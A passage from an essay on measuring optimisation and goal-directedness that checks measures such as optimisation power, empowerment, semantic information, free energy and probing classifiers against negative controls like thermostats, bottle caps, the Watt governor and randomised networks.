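But some simple devices meet the criterion too. The cost-minimising thermostat at the end of the previous section searches through five power levels using an explicit objective. A thermostat that looked up the same choices in a precomputed table would behave identically but would not be an optimiser. Anyone who thinks the two devices equally lack agency will count the first as a false positive. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned about systems that push the world coherently towards an unsafe objective, and they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether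 search is either necessary or sufficient for that.

### Selection, control and the thermostat

Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that the search requirement covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. In selection, a process can try many candidates, evaluate each one and keep the best, as when a program tests thousands of bridge designs in simulation. In control, there is only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer along a single path using partial feedback and can't go back to try another.

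Demski places the bottle cap near the bottom of a rough scale because it has no meaningful sensors or actuators. The thermostat is next, since it senses an error and corrects it. Plants are like very complicated thermostats with no explicit target, and a guided missile may also have a simple model of where its target is. A chess program is a controller in each game, because every move counts, but it chooses its moves by searching through many possible ones. Demski thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere below the chess program on this scale, so a test for search would miss some agent-like systems. Those systems could also be dangerous, since a powerful controller might cause serious harm without planning it.

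Demski suggests that somebody could invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a high one, which would make the cap a negative control and the thermostat a positive control. The post offers no formula, so nobody can yet check whether such a measure would work. We can't call a thermostat's high score a false positive until we know what the measure is meant to detect, because a high score would be wrong for a measure of internal search but correct for a measure of feedback control.

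Demski also explains why outcome scores are less reliable for controllers. In selection, the candidates and the objective are explicit, so we can compare the winner with a random candidate. A controller takes only one path, so we have to decide what else could have happened. Demski is unsure how fundamental the distinction is, and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, since a chess program can be analysed as either.

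### A ball in a bowl

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) asks whether a whole physical system is an "optimising system", rather than which object in it is the optimiser. An optimising system tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, builders on a construction site will finish the house even if somebody removes a few walls overnight.

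The capped bottle fails Flint's test. Flint takes both the basin and the target set to be every arrangement with the water inside the bottle, so the system doesn't move towards a smaller set of arrangements. If someone takes a drop of water out, the cap does nothing to bring it back. As for the liver, Flint thinks it is a mistake to look for the part that does the optimising, just as it would be a mistake to call a fuel pump the "engine of locomotion" because a car can't move without it.

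A ball in a bowl passes, as does Flint's own example of a ball in a valley. The ball settles at the bottom wherever in the bowl it starts, and rolls back if someone pushes it partway up the side. Suppose the bowl is 20 cm across, measured from above, and the ball always stops within 1 mm of the centre. The target covers one ten-thousandth of the bowl's area. If the baseline makes every position in the bowl equally likely, the ball's optimisation power is 13.3 bits. This is less than the cap's 20 bits, so the two approaches rank the objects in opposite orders in this example.

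Philosophers disagreed about such cases long before Flint. Lee and McShea, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, report Ernest Nagel's view that a homing torpedo is goal-directed but a ball in a bowl only appears to be. When the target ship moves, the direction of its sound changes, and several parts of the torpedo respond together to turn the rudder. The ball has no such organisation. A thermostat resembles the torpedo because its sensor and heater work together to correct the temperature. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, accepts that simple systems of this kind are optimisers and calls agents a more interesting class of them. A companion page, *Order-theoretic optimization*, says that a ball rolling downhill is optimising, even though it has no feelings about doing so.

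Flint doesn't claim that every optimising system is an agent, and gives a tree as an example of one that is not a goal-directed agent. The ball is therefore a false positive only if somebody uses the definition to detect agency. Flint also treats optimisation as a matter of degree, and the ball is a weak optimiser. A barrier placed across the bowl would stop it, whereas a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. The thermostat scores well above the ball on another of Flint's scales, which is how easily a tiny change gives the system a new target. A small turn of the dial is enough for the thermostat, but someone would have to reshape the bowl to change the ball's target.

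Whether a system meets the definition still depends on the target someone chooses. Flint says that balls moving around a billiard table are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all end up. That is true of their positions, but friction will stop the balls wherever they are. If the target set is "all the balls at rest", the table reaches it from almost any starting point and despite any nudge. A passive object can even keep water in a bottle, as a cap does, and meet the definition. Suppose an open bottle of dry silica gel, a drying agent, stands in a sealed box of damp air. Most of the vapour ends up in the bottle wherever it starts, and if someone puts a little back into the air, the gel absorbs it again. The gel has no more agency than the cap, but it draws water into the bottle, while the cap only keeps water from leaving. Flint's essay includes neither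 the silica gel example nor the one with the balls at rest as the target.

### The baseline decides the score

The hiker's cap scored 20 bits because the baseline was an open bottle in a rucksack. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls the baseline a default distribution, and lets it describe what would happen if we did nothing or took some default action, or how things stood before we acted. These options can give very different scores for the same bottle.

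Suppose the hiker's default is to leave the open bottle standing on a shelf at home, where each portion has a 99% chance of still being there after a week. The probability that all 20 portions remain is then 0.99^20, or 0.82, and the cap scores only 0.29 bits. The table adds two more baselines.

| Baseline | Chance that each portion is in the bottle | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open bottle in a rucksack | 0.5 | 20 |
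| Open bottle on a shelf | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Full bottle before the trip | 1 | 0 |
| Each portion anywhere in a 50 m³ room | 0.00002 | 312 |

The cap and the outcome are the same in every row. The last baseline treats every location as equally likely, but water doesn't spread evenly around rooms, so this isn't a neutral choice. The number of portions is also arbitrary, and dividing the water into 40 portions instead of 20 would double every score in the table. A researcher could therefore make the cap pass as a negative control by choosing the shelf baseline, or discredit the measure by choosing the room baseline.

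A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so it should take more optimisation in the desert. But the default distribution will reflect this only if whoever chooses it already knows how hard it is to get a taco in each place, which is close to what we wanted to measure. The commenter also disliked having a property of the world depend on somebody's beliefs about what might have happened.

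An experiment can remove some of this subjectivity. We could send a hundred hikers out with open bottles, record how much water is left in each, and use those results as the baseline. This would measure how much difference the cap makes on that kind of trip. We would still have to choose whether to compare the cap with no cap, a loose cap or a cork. A cork would work about as well as the cap, so using it as the baseline would reduce the cap's score to almost nothing.

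The thermostat's score changes with the baseline in the same way. In the version of the two-state room that is cold at 90% of readings, a heater controlled by coin flips makes the room comfortable half the time. A thermostat that gets all 20 readings right scores 20 bits against that baseline. A heater stuck on makes the room comfortable 90% of the time, and the thermostat scores only 3.0 bits against it. MEG avoids this particular choice by always using uniform guessing as its baseline.

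Accounting for the strength of preferences doesn't solve the problem. Optimisation power depends only on the ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't reflect whether the best outcome is slightly or vastly better than the next. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a proposal by John Wentworth that converts utilities into probabilities and measures the result in bits. The difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utility. Doubling every utility expresses the same preferences but doubles the number of bits, so the choice of scale is as arbitrary as the choice of baseline.

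For a bottle, we at least know what to remove to construct the baseline. In other systems, we would first have to decide which part is doing the optimising, and Flint argues that a tree has no such part. To construct a baseline "without the optimiser", we would then have to assume an answer to the question that the measure was meant to settle. Tugby, in *The property of goal‐directedness*, finds a similar difficulty in philosophical theories that define goal-directedness by what a system would do in other circumstances. Such theories are hard to state without making them circular, trivial or open to counterexamples.

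## How do information and free-energy measures score simple physical systems?

A bottle cap scored 20 bits of optimisation power because of the outcome ranking and baseline somebody chose. Some measures from information theory and theoretical neuroscience don't require a goal, so nobody can raise a jammed heater's score by choosing a goal to suit it. But they depend on other choices, such as the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and some of those choices give a thermostat, a lamp or even a rock a high score.

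### Empowerment

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a system's actions could carry about what its sensors register later. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, define it as

E(s₀) = max over p(a) of I(A; O_τ | S₀ = s₀)

Here s₀ is the starting state, A is a sequence of actions, and O_τ is the sensor reading τ steps later. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) on action sequences. Empowerment is 0 bits if the actions have no effect, and log₂ N bits if they can reliably produce any of N distinguishable states. Klyubin and colleagues introduced the measure in 2005 as a substitute for a specific goal, based on the idea that organisms tend to seek states where they have more influence.

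In the two-state room, turning the heater on at 18 °C leads to 20 °C, and leaving it off leads to 16 °C. If a controller heats with probability ½, its action carries 1 bit of information about the final temperature, the most that two actions can carry. The table, which isn't in the paper, compares this maximum with the information that each controller's actions carry from 18 °C.

| Controller | Empowerment (bits) | Information its actions carry (bits) |
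|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 |
| Coin that heats 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 |
| Working thermostat | 1 | 0 |
| Expert engineer keeping the room comfortable | 1 | 0 |

Every controller in the table has the same heater, so they all have the same empowerment. The maximum in the calculation replaces a controller's actual behaviour with the most informative behaviour available to it. Takahashi and Hayashi accept this, writing that empowerment is "not meant to score a particular controller implementation". They treat it as a property of the link between a body and its environment. The coin's score of 1 bit is therefore a false positive only if one reads empowerment as a measure of agency.

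Removing the maximum would make the measure worse. The score would then depend on the controller, as the last column shows, but the random policy would score highest and both competent controllers would score zero. Anyone who knows that the room is at 18 °C already knows that the engineer will heat it, so the action adds no information.

The suitable negative control for empowerment is a switch with a cut wire, which scores 0 by definition. The score of a heater that is stuck on depends on which actions the modeller lists. It scores 0 if "on" is the only action, but 1 if the modeller also lists "off", which the heater never takes. The same question of what a stuck heater could have done arose for Everitt and colleagues' capability-adjusted score.

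The score also depends on the sensor, because Takahashi and Hayashi measure influence on the sensor reading unless they state otherwise. Suppose a thermostat registers only whether the room is below 20 °C. From 18 °C, its two actions lead to different readings, so it scores 1 bit. From 22 °C, they lead to 24 °C and 20 °C, neither of which is below 20 °C, so it scores 0. A coin-flipping switch with no thermometer scores 0 from either temperature because it has no sensor, not because it acts randomly. If influence is measured on the full state of the room instead, a variant they call state empowerment, every controller again scores 1 bit.

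A longer horizon raises the empowerment score without any change to the device. If nothing resets the room between readings, three steps from 18 °C can end at 12, 16, 20 or 24 °C, which gives 2 bits, and seven steps give 3 bits. Accounting for energy use doesn't usefully separate the controllers either. Takahashi and Hayashi propose dividing empowerment by the energy it uses, including energy for sensing and computing where the link between action and reading needs them. A coin-flipping circuit could then score slightly higher than a thermostat if it used less power than the thermostat's electronics.

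### Semantic information

A measure that depends on how a system uses information might do better. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to keep existing. They suggest that the more of this information a physical system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent.

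The researcher takes a large collection of systems, each in its own environment, and shuffles them so that every system lands in an environment that another system came from. Shuffling removes only the match between the systems and their environments. After a period τ, the researcher compares how well the shuffled and unshuffled systems have survived. The difference is the value of the information.

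Survival needs a number too, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy. A living bacterium can be in only a tiny fraction of the arrangements that its atoms allow, so a population whose states have spread out widely must be mostly dead. With S for entropy in bits,

value of information = S(shuffled systems at time τ) − S(unshuffled systems at time τ)

Some of a system's information may not matter for its survival. To find the part that does, the researcher merges some of the environment's states so that the system can no longer tell them apart, and looks for the merging that removes the most information without reducing survival. The remaining information is the semantic information.

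Their computed example is a simulated food-seeker that starts in the middle of five locations and knows where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It can eat from one location away, so it can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle locations. Which of the three holds the food makes no difference, and merging them leaves 1.37 bits of semantic information, about 60% of the total. After five steps the value of the information is about 22.1 bits, because a food-seeker that goes too long without food enters a high-entropy state that represents death. In a variant that moves away from the food, the value is negative.

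### Rocks, hurricanes and a heated room

Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss two non-living systems and one living one, using arguments instead of calculations. Rocks swapped between fields would be no more likely to crumble into dust within a year, so the value of their information is very low. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air would be in much the same condition an hour later. Birds that had hidden food and were then moved to a different forest wouldn't be able to find it, and more of them would die within the year.

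The rock is a good negative control because a measure that rewarded persistence alone would score it above the bird. But its low score depends on which rocks and places the researcher includes. Suppose half the rocks on a coast are soft and half are hard, and the soft ones lie only in sheltered places because the surf destroyed the others long ago. Shuffling moves half of the soft rocks into the surf, where they crumble over centuries. If a crumbled rock can end up in any of about a million arrangements (20 bits), the entropy rises from 1 bit to 6.5. These rocks therefore have 1 bit of semantic information with a value of 5.5 bits, although they sense nothing. The hurricane's low score likewise depends on moving it only to places where hurricanes can persist.

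The second version of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, observed semantic information, would exclude the coastal rocks. It counts only information that flows into the system during the period being measured. A soft rock in a sheltered spot gains no new information from its surroundings, so it scores zero.

A thermostat is harder to exclude. Suppose a room starts at 20 °C, and the weather is equally likely to cool or warm it by 2 degrees over the next hour. The heater also changes the temperature: the room gains 2 degrees if it is on and loses 2 if it is off. A thermostat with an outdoor sensor has already set the heater's switch to suit the weather. The "system" is the switch and the air in the room.

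Without shuffling, the room always ends at 20 °C and only the switch varies, so the entropy is 1 bit. With shuffling, the switch no longer matches the weather, and four results are equally likely: on at 20 °C, on at 24 °C, off at 20 °C and off at 16 °C. This raises the entropy to 2 bits, so the value of the information is 1 bit. The table gives the same calculation for three other devices. Its last column replaces negative entropy with the probability that the room ends at 20 °C, since Kolchinsky and Wolpert also allow survival to mean the probability of being in a specified set of states.

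| Switch and room | Information about the weather (bits) | Value, using entropy (bits) | Change in chance of 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Thermostat wired backwards | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Switch set by a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heater stuck on | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin and the stuck heater always score zero, as negative controls should, because semantic information can't exceed the total information a system has about its environment, and these two have none.

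Semantic information doesn't exclude the working thermostat. All of the thermostat's 1 bit is semantic, so its ratio of semantic to total information is 100%, compared with 60% for the food-seeker. The version that counts only incoming information doesn't exclude it either, because a switch that starts out unrelated to the weather and then responds to it gains 1 bit. Negative entropy also fails to separate the working thermostat from the backwards one, which leaves the room at 16 °C or 24 °C just as predictably. Kolchinsky and Wolpert warn that a system can have low entropy and still be unlikely to be in a state where it survives.

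The thermostat passes as a negative control if the system's boundary excludes the room. The system is then a switch that is on half the time and off half the time, whether or not anyone shuffles it. Its survival doesn't depend on the weather, so its information has zero value. This matches the common intuition that the householder, not the device, has a stake in the room's temperature. Kolchinsky and Wolpert similarly treat an artificial pancreas, which measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin, as part of the environment, and the person as the system whose survival is in question.

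However, to avoid choosing the boundary by taste, they propose, among other things, detecting agents automatically by searching for the boundaries, timescales and starting distributions that give the highest semantic information. In this example, the search would rank the thermostat plus room (1 bit) above the thermostat alone (0 bits) and identify the heated room as the agent. They leave open which of their quantities would detect agents best.

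### The free energy principle and the Watt governor

The free energy principle makes a broader claim. In the form that Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examine in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, any self-organising system with a suitable statistical boundary can be interpreted as inferring the state of its surroundings from its inputs. The boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables such that, once we know their values, knowing the inside of the system doesn't help us predict the outside. Free energy is an upper limit on how surprising the system's inputs are under a model of what causes them. A system can lower it by improving its estimate of those causes or by acting to make its inputs fit the estimate. The principle doesn't score systems, but the claim that a system behaves as if it were inferring and acting needs a negative control as much as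 a score does.

In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) chose the Watt governor, a mechanical speed regulator for steam engines. The engine turns a vertical spindle from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in cognitive science in the 1990s as a device that regulates well without representing or computing anything. If even the governor performs inference according to a theory, it is less impressive that a brain does too.

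Baltieri and colleagues found it in four steps.

1. They wrote down a model of the engine as if from the governor's point of view. The "observation" is the angle of the arms, ψ. It equals a hidden state x plus noise, and x returns to a resting angle ψ₀ at a rate α, with some noise of its own.
2. They wrote the free energy of this model, with μ as the estimate of x and μ′ as the estimate of its rate of change:

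   F ≈ ½ [π_z (ψ − μ)² + π_w (μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²] + constant

   The first term is the error in predicting the angle and the second is the error in predicting how the hidden state moves. The weights π_z and π_w express how precise each prediction is.
3. They assumed that α is very large. The estimate μ then settles at ψ₀ almost immediately, and the only way left to reduce the error is to act on the angle.
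4. They set the remaining constants, including π_z = k/I, where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and k relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque. The rule for action becomes

   da/dt = −sin(ψ₀) × (k/I) × (ψ − ψ₀)

This is the standard equation for how the engine's speed changes near its steady state. If the arms are twice as far above their resting angle, the engine slows twice as fast. So the negative control fails in the sense that a device van Gelder offered as the opposite of an inferring mind can be described as one.

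The derivation shows that a system needs very little to fit this description. The governor's "expectation" is simply the angle at which the machine settles, much as the goal Dennett gave the lectern was to stay where it was. Step 4 treats a heavier flywheel as a less precise sense of the arms' angle only because that makes the equations match. The result also reproduces the coupled machine's equation for the engine's speed but not its two equations for the movement of the arms. Baltieri and colleagues add that we could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

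They think the model belongs to the scientist and that looking for it inside the governor is a category mistake, so they don't conclude that governors infer. They compare this mistake to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and then applies the force given by Coulomb's law. They argue that because virtually any system has a description of this kind, having one explains little about cognition. They still think the mathematics is useful for connecting ideas from control theory, psychology and neuroscience.

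### Being a model and having one

A defender of the free energy principle can accept the derivation and deny that it is a false positive. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, say that we should think of the governor as being a model of its environment from an observer's perspective, not as having a model that it uses to make inferences. A brain that predicts its sensory input is better described as having a model. They connect this difference to imagination, voluntary action and thinking about what might have happened.

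They also offer a test, under which the hypothesis that a system has a model is justified if it leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made otherwise. The governor seems to fail, because its equations of motion already predict everything that describing it as making inferences would. A bird that hides food seems to pass, because supposing that it remembers the location leads us to predict that it will return there even after somebody has moved the food, which few observers could have predicted from its physiology.

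This test makes the governor a usable negative control, but the result again depends on the observer, because a prediction is new only if the observer couldn't already make it. Nozick's Martians, with their unlimited knowledge of physics, would need no models to predict the bird. The thermostat that tests its heater each morning is hard to classify even for ordinary observers. If we suppose that it has a one-bit model of its heater, we predict that it will reverse its rule the day after someone swaps in an air conditioner. Somebody who had read its circuit diagram would predict the same thing without mentioning a model. Seth and colleagues say the distinction comes in degrees, but they don't give a scale for placing such a device.

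### When the principle's conditions fail

Aguilera and colleagues instead doubt that the general principle applies to most systems. They tested its conditions on the simplest systems that could plausibly meet them, in which variables influence each other weakly and linearly, and random noise affects all of them. Each variable is external, sensory, active or internal, and the external and internal variables affect each other only through the sensory and active ones.

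Such an arrangement does not guarantee a Markov blanket. Aguilera and colleagues worked out the statistics beyond the first approximation and generally found a direct correlation between inside and outside wherever one sensory or active variable influenced both. The correlation vanishes only if the parameters happen to cancel, or in special layouts such as a weakly coupled one-way loop.

The principle also requires that the circulating flows keeping a system away from equilibrium stay within each of the four groups. In the linear systems, influence between groups must therefore be equally strong in both directions, and some links must be missing. Aguilera and colleagues point out that living things typically don't meet this condition, because exchanges between an organism and its surroundings are often stronger in one direction.

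A thermostat isn't like this either. Room temperature moves the sensor and the sensor moves the switch, but the switch doesn't push back on the sensor with equal force. A linear approximation of a thermostat would therefore probably fail the condition. But using the condition to make the principle more specific would also exclude most organisms, which are the positive controls.

Even where these conditions hold, the free-energy principle can misdescribe how a system behaves, because it treats the average direction in which the system moves from a given blanket state as the way its average state changes over time. In simulations by Aguilera and colleagues with couplings of 0.1 in either direction, a path that followed the principle's equation drifted away like a random walk while the real system didn't, even after they reduced the noise parameter from 0.1 to 0.001. In the weak-coupling approximation,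 the two quantities agree only when there is no noise and the system observes its environment without affecting it. This excludes every regulator, because regulators act on their environment.

Some later statements of the free-energy principle claim only that systems look like they are inferring on average. Aguilera and colleagues reply with a comparison to evolution. The members of a population may maximise fitness on average, but knowing this is very little help in predicting what one animal will do next.

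Their result is compatible with the governor derivation, because Baltieri and colleagues built a model by hand for one machine and chose its constants to fit, which doesn't require the general theorem to be true. A description in terms of inference was easy to construct for the governor, but the linear systems show that such a description doesn't follow automatically from the principle. Neither result gives a reason to treat such a description as evidence of agency.

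### Autonomy measures on evolved automata

The measures discussed so far have mostly been tested on different systems, which makes them hard to compare. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) applied a wide range of measures to the same set of small artificial agents. Each agent is a network of binary units with up to four hidden units between its sensors and motors. The networks evolved in simulation to follow a path where symbols mark left and right turns.

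The task had three versions, with 50 evolutionary runs each. In the first, each of the two symbols had a fixed meaning. In the second, their meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so an agent could benefit from working them out and remembering them. The third used four symbols with random meanings. Albantakis analysed the 97 agents that completed every path: 50 from the first version, 31 from the second and 16 from the third.

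One of the measures, which Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2008, is the information that a system's previous state gives about its next state once we already know the recent history of its environment:

A_m = H(V_t | E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m}) − H(V_t | V_{t−1}, E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m})

Here V is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, m is the number of past steps and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Albantakis used four past steps and took the sensor readings as the state of the environment. Agents with fixed symbols scored close to 0 bits, and agents with changing symbols scored about 1 bit. Scores varied little within each version of the task. The extra bit probably records what the symbols mean in the current trial.

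The study has no thermostats or random policies among its agents, so the following calculations are not from the paper. The formula correctly gives a score of 0 to a simple example of each. An ordinary thermostat's output follows from the last temperature reading, so both terms are 0. For a switch that flips a coin at every step, both terms are 1, because knowing its previous state doesn't make its next state any less uncertain.

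Suppose a lamp flips a coin at midnight and then stays on or off all day. During the day, the room's history leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp's state, and the lamp's own previous state removes that uncertainty. The lamp therefore scores 1 bit, the same as the agents that remember what a symbol means. Albantakis raises a related worry that looking further back in the environment's history may eventually explain away everything a system has learned, leaving only random noise from its own units. An agent's memory of a symbol would then score zero, while the lamp would still score 1 bit.

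A thermostat that switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C would have the opposite problem. If the last four readings were all 20 °C, you couldn't tell from them whether the heater is on, so the thermostat would score above zero. Looking back to when the temperature last reached 19 or 21 °C would lower the score again.

Integrated information, written Φ, handles the lamp better. It measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another beyond what the parts can account for separately. In these networks, Φ is zero by definition unless at least two hidden units influence each other, directly or through other units. The lamp's single memory cell influences only itself, so the lamp scores zero, as a negative control should. But most of the agents from the fixed-symbol task also lack such a loop, and every one of them completed its paths. If successful navigation is the positive control, Φ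 misses most of that group. Albantakis argues that two systems with identical behaviour can differ in autonomy because of how they produce it, and so would not call these misses.

*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy* takes a different approach to checking such measures.

Its experiments applied measures closely related to A_m to reinforcement-learning agents in various environments, and the results matched intuitions about autonomy. As the lamp shows, this agreement depends on which systems are tested.

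Albantakis's agents can also score very differently on different measures. A third measure estimates how much of the direct cause of an agent's movements lies in its hidden units rather than its sensors, and it didn't correlate with any of the other autonomy measures. Two networks from the fixed-symbol task both followed every path to the end, but their scores differed. One scored high on the third measure but had a Φ of zero and a low score on a version of A_m that artificially sets the sensors to every possible state. The other scored low on the third measure and in the middle on that version of A_m.

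## What serves as a negative control for a neural network?

Albantakis's automata had at most four hidden units, few enough to calculate a score from their complete wiring. For a large neural network, researchers usually train a probe instead, which is a small classifier that predicts some property from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. If a probe can predict where an agent's goal is from the agent's activations, that may be evidence that the network represents the goal.

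A thermostat is a poor negative control for such a score. We could write it as a network with a single unit, whose activation is the room's temperature minus the setting. A probe for "is the room too cold?" would always be right, because the sign of the activation gives the answer. The language model GPT-OSS-20B produces 2,880 numbers per layer for each word or word fragment. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of these numbers with a threshold, can almost always fit any yes-or-no labels for up to 2,881 examples, even random labels. With the thermostat's one number, it can do this for only two examples. The thermostat therefore lacks the feature most likely to cause a false positive, which is a large number of activations, just as the boulder lacked the feature most likely to cause one in measures of behaviour.

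Several controls are closer to the real case:

- An untrained network has the same architecture with random weights. If a probe does equally well on it, the information may come straight from the input.
- Shuffled labels attach wrong answers to the examples. A probe that still scores well must be memorising the examples or using some other pattern in the data.
- A random policy shows what aimless choices would score on a test of behaviour.
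- A network trained on a different task shows whether the score responds to the goal in question or to training of any kind.

### Control tasks and randomised networks

Researchers studying how language models represent grammar faced the same problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to memorise the label for each word.

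A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real labels correctly and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real labels, but it could have got most of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two accuracies its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

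Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a probing method that predicted 74.48% of the random labels correctly, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The control relies on activations containing no information about the random labels, but those labels depend on the word's identity, which activations do contain.

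Untrained networks test for a different error. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, that most affected a network's output. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "responses" in its brain, because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction.

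The paper also uses untrained networks in a statistical test. It trains the same probe on the real network and on 100 randomised copies. To get the p-value, it counts the copies that score at least as high as the real network, adds one, and divides by 101. On film reviews, probes for positive or negative sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, another language model, but no layer was significantly better than the randomised copies. In a second experiment, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's word embeddings, the vectors it starts from, explained about 45% of the variation. After passing through layers with random weights, they explained about 38%. The trained model was clearly better only in its final layers.

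A navigation agent usually receives the goal's location as part of its input, so a probe could find that location even in an untrained network. But if the untrained network is used as the baseline, it automatically passes as a negative control, so testing the measure's specificity requires a different control.

Other researchers have found the same weakness in sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can try to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that the features often got similar interpretability scores whether or not the language model had been trained. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead, which lowered its interpretability score only from 0.90 to 0.87. In their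 positive control, which used artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

Shuffled-label controls have also become more precise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

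### A classifier that rewards movement

Xu and Rivera made an early attempt to train a classifier for goal-directedness. It separated policies optimal for random rewards from uniformly random ones, mainly by how often a policy stayed in the same state. In each of the ten states, at least one of the four actions led straight back to that state. Adding other features to this measure of staying put raised accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression.

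The feature works because an optimal policy usually heads for a rewarding loop of states and gains little by stopping on the way. A uniformly random policy stays put in about a quarter of states. The natural test is therefore a policy that chooses at random among the actions that leave its current state.

A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, suggests that this policy would score high. If exactly one of the four actions in each state leaves the state unchanged, a uniformly random policy avoids that action in all ten states with probability 0.75^10, or 5.6%. If half of the optimal policies also avoid it everywhere, a classifier using only this feature would give the aimless mover a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.056), or 0.90, of being goal-directed.

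Xu and Rivera ran a similar test in Taxi, a simple game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. They altered trained policies so that the taxi moved in about half of the states where it had stayed put. To their surprise, the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals.

Xu and Rivera also tried to make the policies incoherent. First they changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. Then they swapped every action with its neighbour in the game's numbering, so that north became south and picking up became dropping off. A taxi that drives the wrong way and tries to drop off passengers it hasn't collected is a good negative control, but the classifier failed this test, since the ratings stayed about the same after both changes. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that their classifiers were detecting how often a policy stays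 in one place, although they describe these experiments overall as inconclusive.

The result also depends on the environment. When Xu and Rivera made the effects of actions random, the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards were spread almost evenly over the possible policies, and none came up more than three times. In such an environment, the positive and negative examples are nearly the same population, so no classifier could separate them. In environments where they differ, a harder test would use random policies that stay put as often as the optimal ones, so that the classifier has to find some other difference.

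### Fine-tuned language models without a goalless class

Xu and Rivera also tested LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They expected policies trained on sparse rewards, which are near zero in most states, to look further ahead. To create an equivalent in language, they fine-tuned some copies of the model on maths problems using the prediction error on every token (a word or word fragment), and others using the error on only one or ten random tokens per text. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their activations.

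On copies fine-tuned with a different set of maths problems, the classifier ranked the one-token models as most sparsely trained, then the ten-token models, then those trained on every token. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70% for the dense loss, which uses every token. The classifier also labelled a model trained on people's preferences between answers as sparse about 66% of the time, a result they call tentative.

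Both classes start from the same model and use the same fine-tuning method, so neither the starting model nor the method can explain the difference. Testing on a second dataset makes it unlikely that the classifier memorised particular problems. But the amount of training signal isn't controlled, because a model that learns from one token per text gets far less information from each text. The classifier could be detecting how much fine-tuning changed the model. Scoring the original LLaMA-2-7B would help check this. If the classifier labelled it sparse, the classifier would probably be responding to a lack of fine-tuning.

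More importantly, neither class lacks goal-directedness, the property the classifier is supposed to detect. Every copy learned to predict the next token of a maths solution, and there is no obvious reason why learning from fewer tokens would make a model plan further ahead. The test can therefore show that the sparsity of the loss is detectable in the activations, but it can't measure the classifier's false positive rate for goal-directedness.

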